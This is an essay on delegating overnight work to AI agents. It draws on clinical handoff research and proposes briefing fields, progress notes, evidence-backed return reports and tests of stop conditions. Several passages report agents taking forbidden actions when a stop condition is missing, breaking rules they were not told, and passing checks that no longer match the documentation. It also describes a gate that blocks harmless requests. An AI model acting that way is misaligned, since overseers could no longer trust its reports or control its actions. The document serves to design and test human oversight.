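An agent doesn't get tired, but its recall gets worse as its context window fills up. A new session starts with an empty window and has only what someone has written down. Choosing whether to restart resembles an anaesthetist's choice about whether to hand over a case, and in both situations it is hard to learn from past results. People tend to restart an agent when the work is going badly, so restarted jobs will look worse on average even if restarting helps.

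Nobody seems to have run the equivalent of HandiCAP on agents. It would be easier than in a hospital, because an experimenter can copy a half-finished job, let the old session continue with one copy and give the other to a new session. Without such a trial, the choice between continuing the old session and starting a new one has to depend on where the useful knowledge is.

Continuing the same session makes sense while the agent is in the middle of a change and much of what it has learned exists only in its context. The end of a stage is a natural time to start a new session, because the results are already in files. For the customer records, one session could build the list of candidate pairs, and a second could merge them. A new session may also help when the requirements have changed, since the agents in *SWE-Clar* seemed to mix up old assumptions with new answers.

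A new session can also catch mistakes that the old one has been treating as correct. In interviews published in 1982, American anaesthetists described 96 incidents in which a colleague relieved them. In 28 of these, the colleague discovered the error or its cause. The interviews can't show how often relief creates errors, but they are a good reason to have a session that did not do the work do the final check. That session should get the original briefing and the results, but not the first agent's explanation of why the results are correct.

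If the software keeps the old session, the new one can ask it questions, much as the German anaesthetists could turn to their supervisor. Doctors go home after a handoff, so agents have an advantage here, but only if the old session still has the answer in its context.

### Compaction and progress notes

The simplest way to continue a long run is compaction, which keeps the same session going. The alternative is a progress note, a file where the agent records what it has done, what it has learned and what comes next. An agent in a new session can read the note and take over.

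Fullington strongly prefers notes. He describes the practice of Steve Yegge, a programmer whose team of AI agents builds a video game. Each agent has a lasting role and a history that continues across sessions. Fullington compares compaction to a discharge summary written by someone who never met the patient. He advises doctors to ask a model for a short note to its successor before closing a long session.

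The comparison is misleading for tools such as Claude Code, where the model that did the work writes the summary itself. Fullington's evidence is also thin. He took the comparison between notes and compaction from his own AI assistant, which told him that "notes I write for my successor" beat a compaction summary. He cites the I-PASS results in support, but those studies did not compare different authors of the same note. He also discloses that he part-owns a medical group with a financial interest in Maticinside.ai.

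There are better reasons to prefer notes over compaction. Compaction happens when the context window is nearly full, which may be in the middle of a step, and the agent usually continues before anyone has read the summary. An agent can write a note after each finished step, and a person can open the file, correct it and see how it changed overnight. Notes also survive a session crash. An agent can use both methods by rereading its notes after compaction.

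A note for the customer records might look like this:

> As of 01:30, I have finished pairs 1 to 2,140 of the 5,300 on the list "candidates". 61 of them are in "unsure". Some phone numbers lack the country code, so I treat two numbers as equal if that is the only difference. I tried sorting by phone number to save time, but that missed customers who have two numbers. The next pair is 2,141. The stop conditions are in the briefing.

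The failed attempt at sorting belongs in the note because the database doesn't show it, and a new session might otherwise try it again. The remark about country codes matters even more, since the sender never approved that rule. The note doesn't restate the stop conditions, because a paraphrase could weaken them, as happened in the experiment where requirements became caveats during handoffs.

A new session should read the original briefing and then the note. Before changing anything, it should compare the note with the files, for example by counting the merges so far. If the count doesn't match, the old session may have stopped between finishing a step and writing it down. Without this check, the new session could repeat work or skip part of it. A mistake in the note could also pass from session to session, as an old diagnosis can on a sign-out sheet.

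### What doctors leave out in the morning

In the morning, the night team has to hand the work back to the day team. *Always Connect*, an article from Toronto's Sunnybrook research institute, describes a study of this return handoff on the medical wards of two hospitals. Researchers observed 26 morning handovers and analysed 141 cases. The trainees who had covered the night left out 40 percent of the clinically important issues. They had also written nothing in the patient's record about 86 percent of the issues, so the day team often couldn't find out from the chart either.

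The teams used three approaches. In 63 percent of cases they went through a written list patient by patient, in 22 percent the trainee had a single opportunity to pass on any issues, and in 15 percent the trainee told a senior member of the team. Going through the list had the fewest omissions. The teams chose their own approach, so better-organised teams may have been more likely to use a list. But the list could also plausibly help, because asking about each patient requires an answer, even if the answer is that nothing happened.

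This suggests that an agent's report should cover the briefing item by item, so if the briefing contains six rules, the report should have a line for each. Asking "Anything to report?" leaves the agent to decide what matters, as the single opportunity did with the trainees.

The 86 percent figure doesn't carry over to AI agents, because most agent software logs every action automatically. The person taking the work back in the morning instead faces a complete log that may be thousands of lines long. Somebody has to turn it into a report without introducing errors.

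### Combining a report with the log

In *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026) tested ways of handing over a task. Thirteen students each spent ten minutes playing a computer game set in a simplified hospital, fetching items and carrying messages for five patients. A memory task interrupted them halfway. They then had five minutes to write a report for an imagined successor.

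The game's log recorded which rooms the students entered and what they picked up or delivered, but not their conversations, so it missed much of what the patients asked for. The students' reports could include those requests but often omitted facts or got names and places wrong.

The researchers' method combines the sources in four steps:

1. A language model and a set of fixed rules turn both sources into short facts in the same format, such as "Lily is in room 1".
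2. The software marks each fact as confirmed by both sources, found in only one, or in conflict.
3. It removes facts that later events have made obsolete. If Lily needed a medicine and then received it, the need disappears.
4. A language model writes the report from the remaining facts.

For comparison, the same model wrote a report directly from the log and the student's text. The researchers then estimated how much searching each report would save a successor and how much harm its false statements would do. The combined cost in the table is the remaining searching plus three times the harm from false statements, so lower is better. All figures are medians.

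| Report | Model | Cost of misinformation | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's own | None | 135.67 | 1,150.51 |
| Log only | GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 274.70 |
| Both sources, summarized directly | GPT-4.1 mini | 180.00 | 773.20 |
| Both sources, reconciled first | GPT-4.1 mini | 45.67 | 370.21 |
| Both sources, summarized directly | GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 203.20 |
| Both sources, reconciled first | GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 233.20 |

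With the small model, reconciling the sources first cut misinformation to about a quarter of the amount in direct summaries, which repeated the students' mistakes and added facts found in neither source. GPT-5.6 Terra did about as well without the extra steps, so a sender with a strong model may not need them.

The log alone also did better on the combined cost than the small model's reconciled report. The reconciled report saved more searching, but it included students' mistakes that could not be corrected from the log, and each mistake counts three times. Bishop and colleagues draw no conclusions from the combined cost because they chose the weight of three themselves. Still, the result illustrates that adding an unreliable account can make a report worse when acting on a false statement does serious harm.

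About 35 percent of the average student's report was advice, such as what to do first, and the scoring gave no credit for it. The study also can't show that one report would have helped a successor more than another, because nobody took over any of the games.

An agent's log usually includes its conversations, so it has fewer gaps than the game's log. But an agent that has been through compaction may write its report from a summary, much as the students wrote from memory. The sender can ask the agent to take every number in the report from the saved files or the log, and to mark any statement it couldn't confirm there.

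### Handoff notes that language models draft in hospitals

Hospitals have begun to use language models for handoff notes. Bishop and colleagues summarize three studies. Hartman and colleagues compared a model's notes with emergency physicians' notes and concluded that the model's notes could be useful but needed careful safety evaluation before hospitals adopted them. In a study by Genes and colleagues, emergency staff reviewed a model's summaries and found omissions and misleading descriptions. Chen and colleagues reported that nurses at several hospitals spent less time on documentation when a model drafted their handover notes, though they had to verify every draft.

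These results support using a model to write the first draft. They are less reassuring about the review that follows, because the note's safety depends on a person noticing what a fluent text leaves out. Studies of finished agent work suggest that people often miss such omissions.

### How people review finished agent work

In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 20 regular users of AI agents to review two or three office tasks each and judge whether an agent had completed them correctly. In some sessions, participants saw only the chat, with the agent's progress and results. In others, they also had a graph of the agent's steps and could open each step to see its inputs and outputs. Every task contained an error, which was in the instructions for two tasks and in the agent's work for the other two.

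| Error | Correct verdicts with chat only | Correct verdicts with the graph |
|---|---|---|
| The agent accepted a fictional place as European when screening job applicants | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| The instructions swapped the destinations of two groups of articles | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The instructions forgot to ask for a separate sheet of non-fiction books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent added all customer reviews to a sheet that should have received only new ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
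| All sessions | 7 of 23 | 15 of 23 |

The graph helped most with errors that changed the structure of the work, such as a missing branch for the third sheet. It helped less with the fictional place, where the agent took the right steps but got a fact wrong.

How people checked seemed to matter even more. Participants who looked only at the output reached the right verdict in 1 of 10 sessions. Those who compared different sources, such as the request and the finished sheet, were right in 17 of 23. One participant saw three CVs in the folder and three entries in the final sheet, and assumed the job was done. The participant compared this to a bank statement, where "you assume the summary is correct without checking each entry".

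These figures are hard to generalize for two reasons. Every task contained an error, so a reviewer who distrusted everything would have scored 100 percent, and the study can't show whether the graph also causes false alarms. Participants also chose how to check, so those who checked carefully may have been better at finding errors for other reasons. It still seems safe to conclude that counting the rows in a finished table is a poor way to review it.

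The two errors in the instructions are a particular problem for the sender, who wrote the briefing. The agent did what it was told, so comparing its work with the briefing would not reveal them. The sender has to compare the result with what they actually wanted, preferably before reading an explanation of why it is correct.

Another model could read the log and point out decisions that deserve attention. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on this task in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* One part of their benchmark uses 100 real programming sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. The models saw only the record before the objection and had to identify the decision and the evidence for it. None scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any of three measures, even when software first organised the record into a graph of linked actions.

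The benchmark also includes 500 small changes that make software differ from its documentation but still pass all its existing tests. For example, a program that should count only exact matches might also accept answers with a similar meaning. An agent could then truthfully report that all tests pass, even though every score would have a different meaning. A second model is worth using as an extra reader, but it will miss too much to replace the agent's own list of decisions or the person's check.

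### What a return report should contain

These findings suggest five parts for the agent's report, each with evidence the reader can check without relying on the agent's word. No study has tested this exact form. The table shows an example for Maria, who checks the customer records at 08:00.

| Part | What the agent reports | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Of 5,300 candidate pairs, I merged 5,104, put 143 in "unsure" and left 41 alone because of open billing disputes. I did not write to the live database. | The merge list has 5,104 lines, and the copy has 5,104 fewer customer records than at the start. The access log shows no writes to the live database. |
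| Departures from the plan | The briefing requires phone numbers to match. I ignored missing country codes, and 212 merges depend on this. | List of the 212 merges, with both original numbers |
| Assumptions | I did not count a missing date of birth as a different one. 87 merges depend on this. | List of the 87 merges |
| Unfinished items | 12 pairs involve customers who signed up three times. The briefing doesn't cover this, so I left them unchanged. Should I merge all three records? | List of the 12 pairs |
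| Checks on each rule | One line for every rule in the briefing, including those that never applied | The query or file behind each line |

The four groups add up to 5,300, so Maria can see that no pair has gone missing. The evidence for the first row comes from the database and its log, so a mistake in the agent's account would show up as a mismatch. Adding "I verified that all merges are correct" would not help, because it is only another statement by the agent.

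The departures and assumptions help most in deciding what to check. Suppose 1 percent of all the merges are wrong. A random sample of 50 would have about a 39 percent chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of including at least one wrong merge, and Maria would need to check about 300 for a 95 percent chance. But if ignoring country codes produced a wrong merge in a quarter of the 212 cases, a random sample of 20 from that list would have about a 99.7 percent chance (1 − 0.75²⁰) of including one.

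She should still check some merges at random, since the agent may have made a decision without recognising it as one. For each one, she can compare the two original records with the matching rule, then with the merged record. This takes longer than reading down the merge list, but this kind of comparison worked for Wu's participants.

The report should begin with anything that needs an answer that morning, in this case the question about the 12 pairs. Maria's answers then have to go somewhere a later session will read them. If she decides that a missing country code doesn't matter, that rule belongs in the context file. If she tells only the agent that did the job, the next session will have to guess again.

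## Building the briefing into a delegation interface and testing it

People who delegate to agents usually type into an empty box, and they can easily forget to include a stop condition when nothing on the screen mentions one. A form with a field for each part of the briefing could help, though hospitals have used such forms for years and staff often leave the most important fields empty.

### What forms achieved in hospitals

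By 2012, Yale–New Haven Hospital had one sign-out template in its electronic records for all specialties. Software filled in details such as name, allergies and admission date, and staff typed in the history and the overnight jobs. *Sign-Out Snapshot* (Schoenfeld, 2013) examined the 457 sheets that five specialties were using on one January evening. Staff had updated 96 percent of them within the past day, but only 49 percent were up to date and also gave the diagnosis or symptoms, the hospital course and the current condition. The template prompted staff for if-then advice, but no specialty gave any for more than 39 percent of its patients.

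The template may still have helped. Internal medicine residents gave the patient's current condition on 59 percent of their sheets, compared with 39 percent in a study from before the hospital had the template. The hospital had also begun to teach interns how to write sign-outs, so we can't attribute the whole increase to the template. Over the same period, the share of sheets that mentioned overnight jobs fell from 99 to 60 percent. Schoenfeld suggests this was because fewer doctors wrote "nothing to do". If so, a night doctor who saw an empty field couldn't tell whether there were no jobs or somebody had forgotten to enter them.

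Software that fills in more of the form doesn't necessarily improve handoffs. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* (Tufts, Damron and Flesher, 2020) describes a 25-bed children's ward in West Virginia where, after an earlier project, nearly every part of I-PASS appeared in at least 97 percent of handoffs. Eighteen months later, the ward introduced CORES, a program that sorts each patient's data under the I-PASS headings and adds new test results automatically. An observer then found that spoken handoffs contained, on average, only 47 percent of the six elements on the checklist. After a one-hour refresher lecture, the figure rose to 67 percent.

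All the residents surveyed thought CORES had improved their handoffs. Tufts and colleagues suspect that residents relied on the program and no longer mentioned what was already on the list. But nobody measured the handoffs just before CORES was introduced, so they might have been even worse without it. The scoring was also strict. The observer credited only 13 percent of handoffs with mentioning illness severity, partly because "doing well" did not count as equivalent to "stable".

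The orthopaedic programme that Stenquist and colleagues studied did better, with more complete handoffs for 18 months. Sustaining this took continual effort from the organisers, who sent reminders after one, three and six months, wrote to individual colleagues who weren't using the template, and introduced it to every new group of residents and fellows. Even so, staff wrote fewer if-then plans over time, and they marked only 1.6 percent of patients as "watchers". Both entries require judgment, although many orthopaedic patients are stable and may not need either.

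The lack of a measurable change in complications is weak evidence against the programme. With about 1,000 patients in each period, the study could reliably detect a drop in a complication that affected 5 percent of patients only if the rate fell by about half.

Training has a similar limit, since the large improvements in following SBAR that *Making Healthcare Safer IV* describes occurred only in classrooms. Having colleagues fill in a new delegation form for invented tasks resembles classroom training, so real briefings from a busy week a few months later would be a better test of whether the form works.

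### Software that looks for omissions

Software could also point out gaps while the sender can still fill them. *Exploring Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Learning and Feedback* (Jalilian, 2026) describes an assistant that listens to simulated handoffs from an operating room to intensive care. A language model sorts what the speakers said under the 38 items of a checklist, and ordinary code then lists the items still empty. Ten pairs of medical students and first-year doctors did one handoff with the assistant and another with a paper checklist.

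The trainees liked the list of missed items, but the experiment can't show whether it reduces omissions. They followed their scripts so closely that their handoffs were nearly complete with either method. The list also appeared only after the conversation had ended. Workload was about the same with both methods, and the trainees rated the assistant slightly less usable than paper (74.3 against 81.4 out of 100), though the difference could be due to chance.

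In a separate check of five scripted conversations, the assistant made 18 errors, or 3.6 per note. It once recorded ephedrine when the speaker had said phenylephrine. Many of the errors came from speech recognition, which a typed briefing avoids, but others could also happen with typed text. For example, one speaker described the blood loss only as "minimal", and the note gave it as about 50 millilitres. If a model adds details like this when it edits a briefing, the agent may mistake the model's guess for the sender's instruction. Having the model list possible gaps without changing the sender's wording is safer.

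Converting instructions into a stricter format has risks. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models that passed a user's requirements to other agents. In one method, a model turned each requirement into an exact quotation and a rule that software could check. When nobody tampered with the messages, two of the three main models broke requirements more often with this method than with ordinary structured fields (11.1 against 2.8 percent, and 16.7 against 8.3 percent). The researchers did not test whether these differences were statistically significant. The paper also cites an experiment in which stating limits explicitly helped, but putting them into typed fields was not reliably better than free text.

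Chen and colleagues also tested a gate that blocks a request if the extracted requirements look incomplete or fail other checks. It would have blocked between 11 and 46 percent of harmless requests, depending on the model. The share of requests completed correctly would have fallen by at most 8.3 percentage points, so most of the blocked requests would not have been completed correctly anyway. Still, senders blocked that often may look for a way around the gate. Software can reliably check that a field is not empty, but a model's judgment that the briefing is incomplete should probably trigger only a warning.

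### Choosing the fields

These results suggest requiring few fields and making the requirements depend on what the agent can do. The table shows one possible layout, which nobody has tested.

| Field | Who or what fills it in | When the task can't start without it |
|---|---|---|
| Data, tools and permissions | Software, from the current settings | Always |
| Goal | Sender, in free text | Always |
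| Worst likely mistake, and whether anyone could undo it | Sender, in one sentence | If the agent can change anything |
| What is off limits | Sender, in free text, or "nothing" | If the agent can change anything |
| Steps that need approval, and from whom | Sender, from a list of what the agent's permissions allow | If the agent can do something irreversible |
| Who can answer questions, and until when | Sender, with a name and a time | If the task will run unattended |
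| If-then plans | Sender, in free text | Never |
| Reasons and background | Sender, in free text | Never |

If-then plans are optional because many tasks don't need one, and senders would fill a compulsory field with generic advice. The field should still appear on the screen with a good example next to it. For instance, the sender of the customer-records job might see "If the file is locked, wait ten minutes, try once more, then skip it and list it."

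Most of the fields are free text because a menu's designers can't anticipate rules like the one about billing disputes. The steps that need approval can be chosen from a menu, because the software can look up which actions the agent's account allows. A sender who sees "write to the live database" there may realise that the agent shouldn't be able to do that.

### What software should fill in

Automatic entry suits facts with an authoritative source, such as the location of tonight's database copy. In *Shift-to-Shift Information Transfer*, a series of interviews about a digital handover form, nurses valued the time automatic entry saved, but one worried that people get too comfortable when they know everything is written down. Software should therefore not fill in fields that require judgment, such as the worst likely mistake, because a sender who sees a plausible entry has little reason to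 think about it.

Even correct entries go out of date. *For Residents, by Residents* cites a finding that half of handoff documents become inaccurate or outdated within six hours of a night shift, mostly because patients' medications change. Entries that point to a live setting, as in a context file, avoid some of this problem. If the agent needs a fixed value, as it does for the database copy, the entry should include the time.

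Many senders will want to start from last week's briefing. In *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record*, clinicians admitted that they sometimes forgot to update text they had copied, especially when they were busy. The screen could show the old briefing beside the new one and leave the fields for tonight's data and stop conditions empty. Filling these in is slower than copying everything, but an old entry could do the most damage there.

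It also helps to store each fact in only one place. *Hidden health IT hazards* compared the transfer note and the handoff document for each of 50 children leaving intensive care. In 14 cases, the documents differed in a way that two physicians considered highly likely to cause a serious error. The rule about billing disputes belongs in both the context file and the briefing. The screen should insert it into the briefing from the context file, so that people have to update it only once.

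### When the agent has to wait

Before starting, the agent should wait for the sender to check its answers to a few test cases. It should also wait for the named person's approval before any step with a stop condition. It can proceed with everything else using safe defaults.

How a sender describes their availability affects how many questions the agent asks. Pu and colleagues tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on incomplete tasks. In 300 runs where the instructions said the user was sitting there waiting for questions, the agent asked 266 questions. When the instructions described a busy executive to be disturbed only to prevent a factual failure, it asked 124. On average, it passed 64.9 percent of the checks on its work in the first case and 56.0 percent in the second. A sender who chooses "do not disturb" just to avoid trivial questions may therefore get worse work. Giving a contact's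 name and the time the sender leaves is more useful, because the agent can ask freely until then.

### Entries made only to satisfy the form

Doctors at a busy Atlanta hospital tried an I-PASS form that they had to fill in for every patient. In *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital*, Kapuria, Hanna and colleagues (2025) report that the doctors used the form 45 percent of the time and stopped when the pilot ended, although 79 percent of survey respondents had been satisfied with handoffs. In interviews, one participant said that people saw the form as "just another thing to check off", and some felt that night staff didn't read the entries. Participants wanted to write entries only for patients who were at risk, needed follow-up or might need if-then advice.

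A delegation screen can follow that suggestion by showing only the goal and data fields when the agent has read-only access. The agent's report can also show senders that their entries matter by including one line for each rule in the briefing, so that they learn the next morning what each entry did. A field that contains "n/a" for weeks should become optional or be removed.

The wording of a field also matters. A sender can easily answer "Constraints" with "be careful with customer data", but "Which records must stay unchanged?" calls for a more specific answer. The sender should also be able to choose "nothing", so that an empty field always means the sender hasn't answered yet. Some people will choose "nothing" out of habit, and feedback on real briefings, as in the I-PASS studies, may be the only remedy.

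### What current products offer

Some agent products already document similar fields. A reusable briefing for the coding agent Devin should begin with the desired outcome and the steps to reach it, according to the guide *Getting Started with Playbooks*. Sections for advice, forbidden actions and what the agent needs from the user are optional. In the *AM-Bench* experiment, agents that didn't know a rule broke it in every job they finished, so it would be safer to make the forbidden actions section mandatory whenever the agent can change something.

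Product features can also change quickly. According to Devin's *Using Playbooks*, playbooks are becoming "skills", and accounts opened since 24 October 2026 have no playbooks. Existing playbooks keep their instructions when they become skills. A team that may switch products should keep its own plain-text copy of its briefing form.

The template in *Writing Playbooks*, from the cloud management tool Escher, covers prohibited actions, steps that need human review, and whether changes are reversible. Destructive procedures need an extra confirmation. *Playbooks Overview* adds that read-only work needs no approval, but a person must approve every step that writes data.

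That last rule would be impractical for the customer records because the agent may write more than 5,000 merges, and the person approving them would soon stop reading. Because the agent works in a copy, one approval before the live database changes is enough. These pages describe what the products do but are not evidence that the fields prevent mistakes.

### A complete briefing

The middle column contains a briefing of about 250 words for the customer-records job. The last column shows the best support for including each line. "Clinical" means evidence from handoffs between clinicians, "agent" means experiments on AI agents, and "reasoning" means the line is supported only by argument.

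| Field | Briefing | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | A wrong merge could show one customer another's invoices. A missed duplicate is only a nuisance. | Clinical |
| Goal | Merge duplicate customer records. Save a list of all merges, with both original record numbers. | Agent |
| Purpose | Support staff need to see each customer's whole history in one place. | Reasoning |
| Data | Work only in tonight's copy of the database, made at 17:30. | Agent |
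| Matching rule | Two records belong to the same customer only if the email address and the phone number both match. | Agent |
| Off limits | Do not merge records of customers with an open billing dispute. | Agent |
| Reason for this limit | Finance needs to see those accounts as they were when the customer complained. Don't use this reason to make exceptions. | Reasoning |
| Addresses | If postal addresses differ, keep the one the customer confirmed last. | Agent |
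| Stop condition | Do not write to the live database until Maria has approved the sample. Only Maria can approve it. Until then, keep working in the copy. | Agent |
| If-then plan | If two matching records have different dates of birth, do not merge them. Add both numbers to the file "unsure" and carry on. At 200 pairs, stop merging and leave Maria a note. | Clinical |
| Anything else | If these instructions don't cover a case, leave the records unchanged, write down your question and go on. | Reasoning |
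| Availability | I can answer questions until 18:00. After that, nobody can until Maria starts at 08:00. | Agent |
| Before you start | Look through the data without changing anything. Then tell me whether you would merge the three pairs in "test pairs", and why. | Agent |
| Report | At the top, put anything Maria must decide. Then write one line for every rule above, with the file or log entry that proves it. | Clinical |

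None of the supporting clinical studies shows that a severity rating, an if-then plan or an item-by-item report reduces harm by itself, so the clinical support is weaker than the label may suggest. The severity line may also help Maria more than the agent, since the damage a mistake could do seems to have little effect on how agents act.

The experiments on agents support including this kind of information, but they did not test these exact sentences, and the briefing as a whole still needs testing. The stop condition has the most direct support, because restoring a similar instruction eliminated forbidden actions.

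### Comparing two versions

To test whether this briefing works better than the two sentences they used to write, the sender could prepare 20 small databases of invented customers and plant difficult cases in each, such as a father and son with the same phone number, an open dispute or a missing date of birth. In each run, the agent gets one database and either the new briefing or the old two sentences. A script then compares the agent's merges with the correct answers, without any information about which version the agent received, and counts the run as a success only if every planted case is right.

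The number of runs depends on the size of the improvement. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates with the two versions, each version needs about this many runs:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent significance level and the 0.84 to 80 percent power, or an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. For a rise from 70 to 85 percent, the result is 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.1275) / 0.0225 ≈ 118.

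| Success rate rises from 70 percent to | Runs needed per version |
|---|---|
| 75 percent | about 1,250 |
| 80 percent | about 290 |
| 85 percent | about 118 |
| 90 percent | about 59 |

Six runs on each of 20 databases gives 120 runs per version. Both versions should use the same databases, so that a difficult one counts equally against both. The formula also assumes the runs are independent, but runs on the same database will tend to succeed or fail together. Forty databases with three runs each would therefore be better than 20 with six, if the sender has time to prepare them.

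A person who tries each version of a briefing five times learns very little about which is better. If the old version succeeds three times and the new one five times, chance could easily explain the difference.

### Testing the stop condition

When testing a stop condition, the sender should count forbidden actions separately from the success rate and include failed attempts. One unauthorised write to the live database could outweigh a hundred successful overnight runs. The agent needs write access to a dummy "live" database during the test, since otherwise the test shows only that the permissions work.

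If the agent breaks the rule in none of 60 runs, its true violation rate could still be as high as about 5 percent, because an agent with that rate would get through 60 runs without a violation about 5 percent of the time (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives a quick estimate of this upper limit. At 5 percent, a nightly job would break the rule about 18 times a year. Lowering the limit to 1 percent would take about 300 runs without a violation, and even 1 percent may be too high for customer data. For the real job, the sender should also remove the agent's write access.

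The runs also need to tempt the agent to touch the live database. It has no reason to do so if it is still merging when the test ends, so some runs should let it finish early. Others could include a note about last month's approval or a message that support staff need the records by morning.

### Removing one field at a time

Comparing two whole briefings doesn't show which lines made the difference, so the sender can remove one line, run the agent again and see whether the results get worse. Sun and colleagues did something similar when they repaired damaged handoffs with either all four parts of a stop condition or all but one. The figures are percentages of 128 runs.

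| Repair | Agent recognised that something blocked the action | Agent chose the forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| All four parts | 99.2 | 0 |
| All but the stop label | 40.6 | 7.0 |
| All but the unmet prerequisite | 90.6 | 0 |
| All but the responsible authority | 92.2 | 0 |
| All but the permitted fallback | 91.4 | 0 |

If the researchers had counted only forbidden actions, three of the parts would have looked unnecessary, but the middle column suggests that each helped a little. Some of the omitted details also remained elsewhere in the damaged handoffs, so the experiment may understate how much each part matters. A sender who removes a rule from a test briefing should remove every mention of it, including the one in the context file.

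The customer-records briefing has 14 lines, so a full test needs 15 versions, or 1,770 runs at 118 per version. Starting with 20 runs per version takes only 300 runs and is enough to notice a drop from 85 to 40 percent, which removing an important fact can cause. With 14 comparisons at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is roughly even, so the sender should repeat the test with new runs for any line that seems to matter.

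A hospital could hardly do this. It would have to withhold possibly important information from night doctors and find enough similar patients for every version. Doctors who had learned to give if-then plans would also keep giving them after the heading was removed from the form. An agent starts each run without these habits, as long as the sender turns off any memory that carries over between sessions.

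If removing a line doesn't change the results, the sender has to work out why before deleting it permanently. The agent may have found the information by itself, in which case the line can go. Another line may have made up for the missing one. "Work only in tonight's copy" and the stop condition both keep the agent out of the live database, so the sender should also try removing them together. The test may also never have created the situation the line was written for. The instruction to stop at 200 unsure pairs makes no difference in a database with 100 records.
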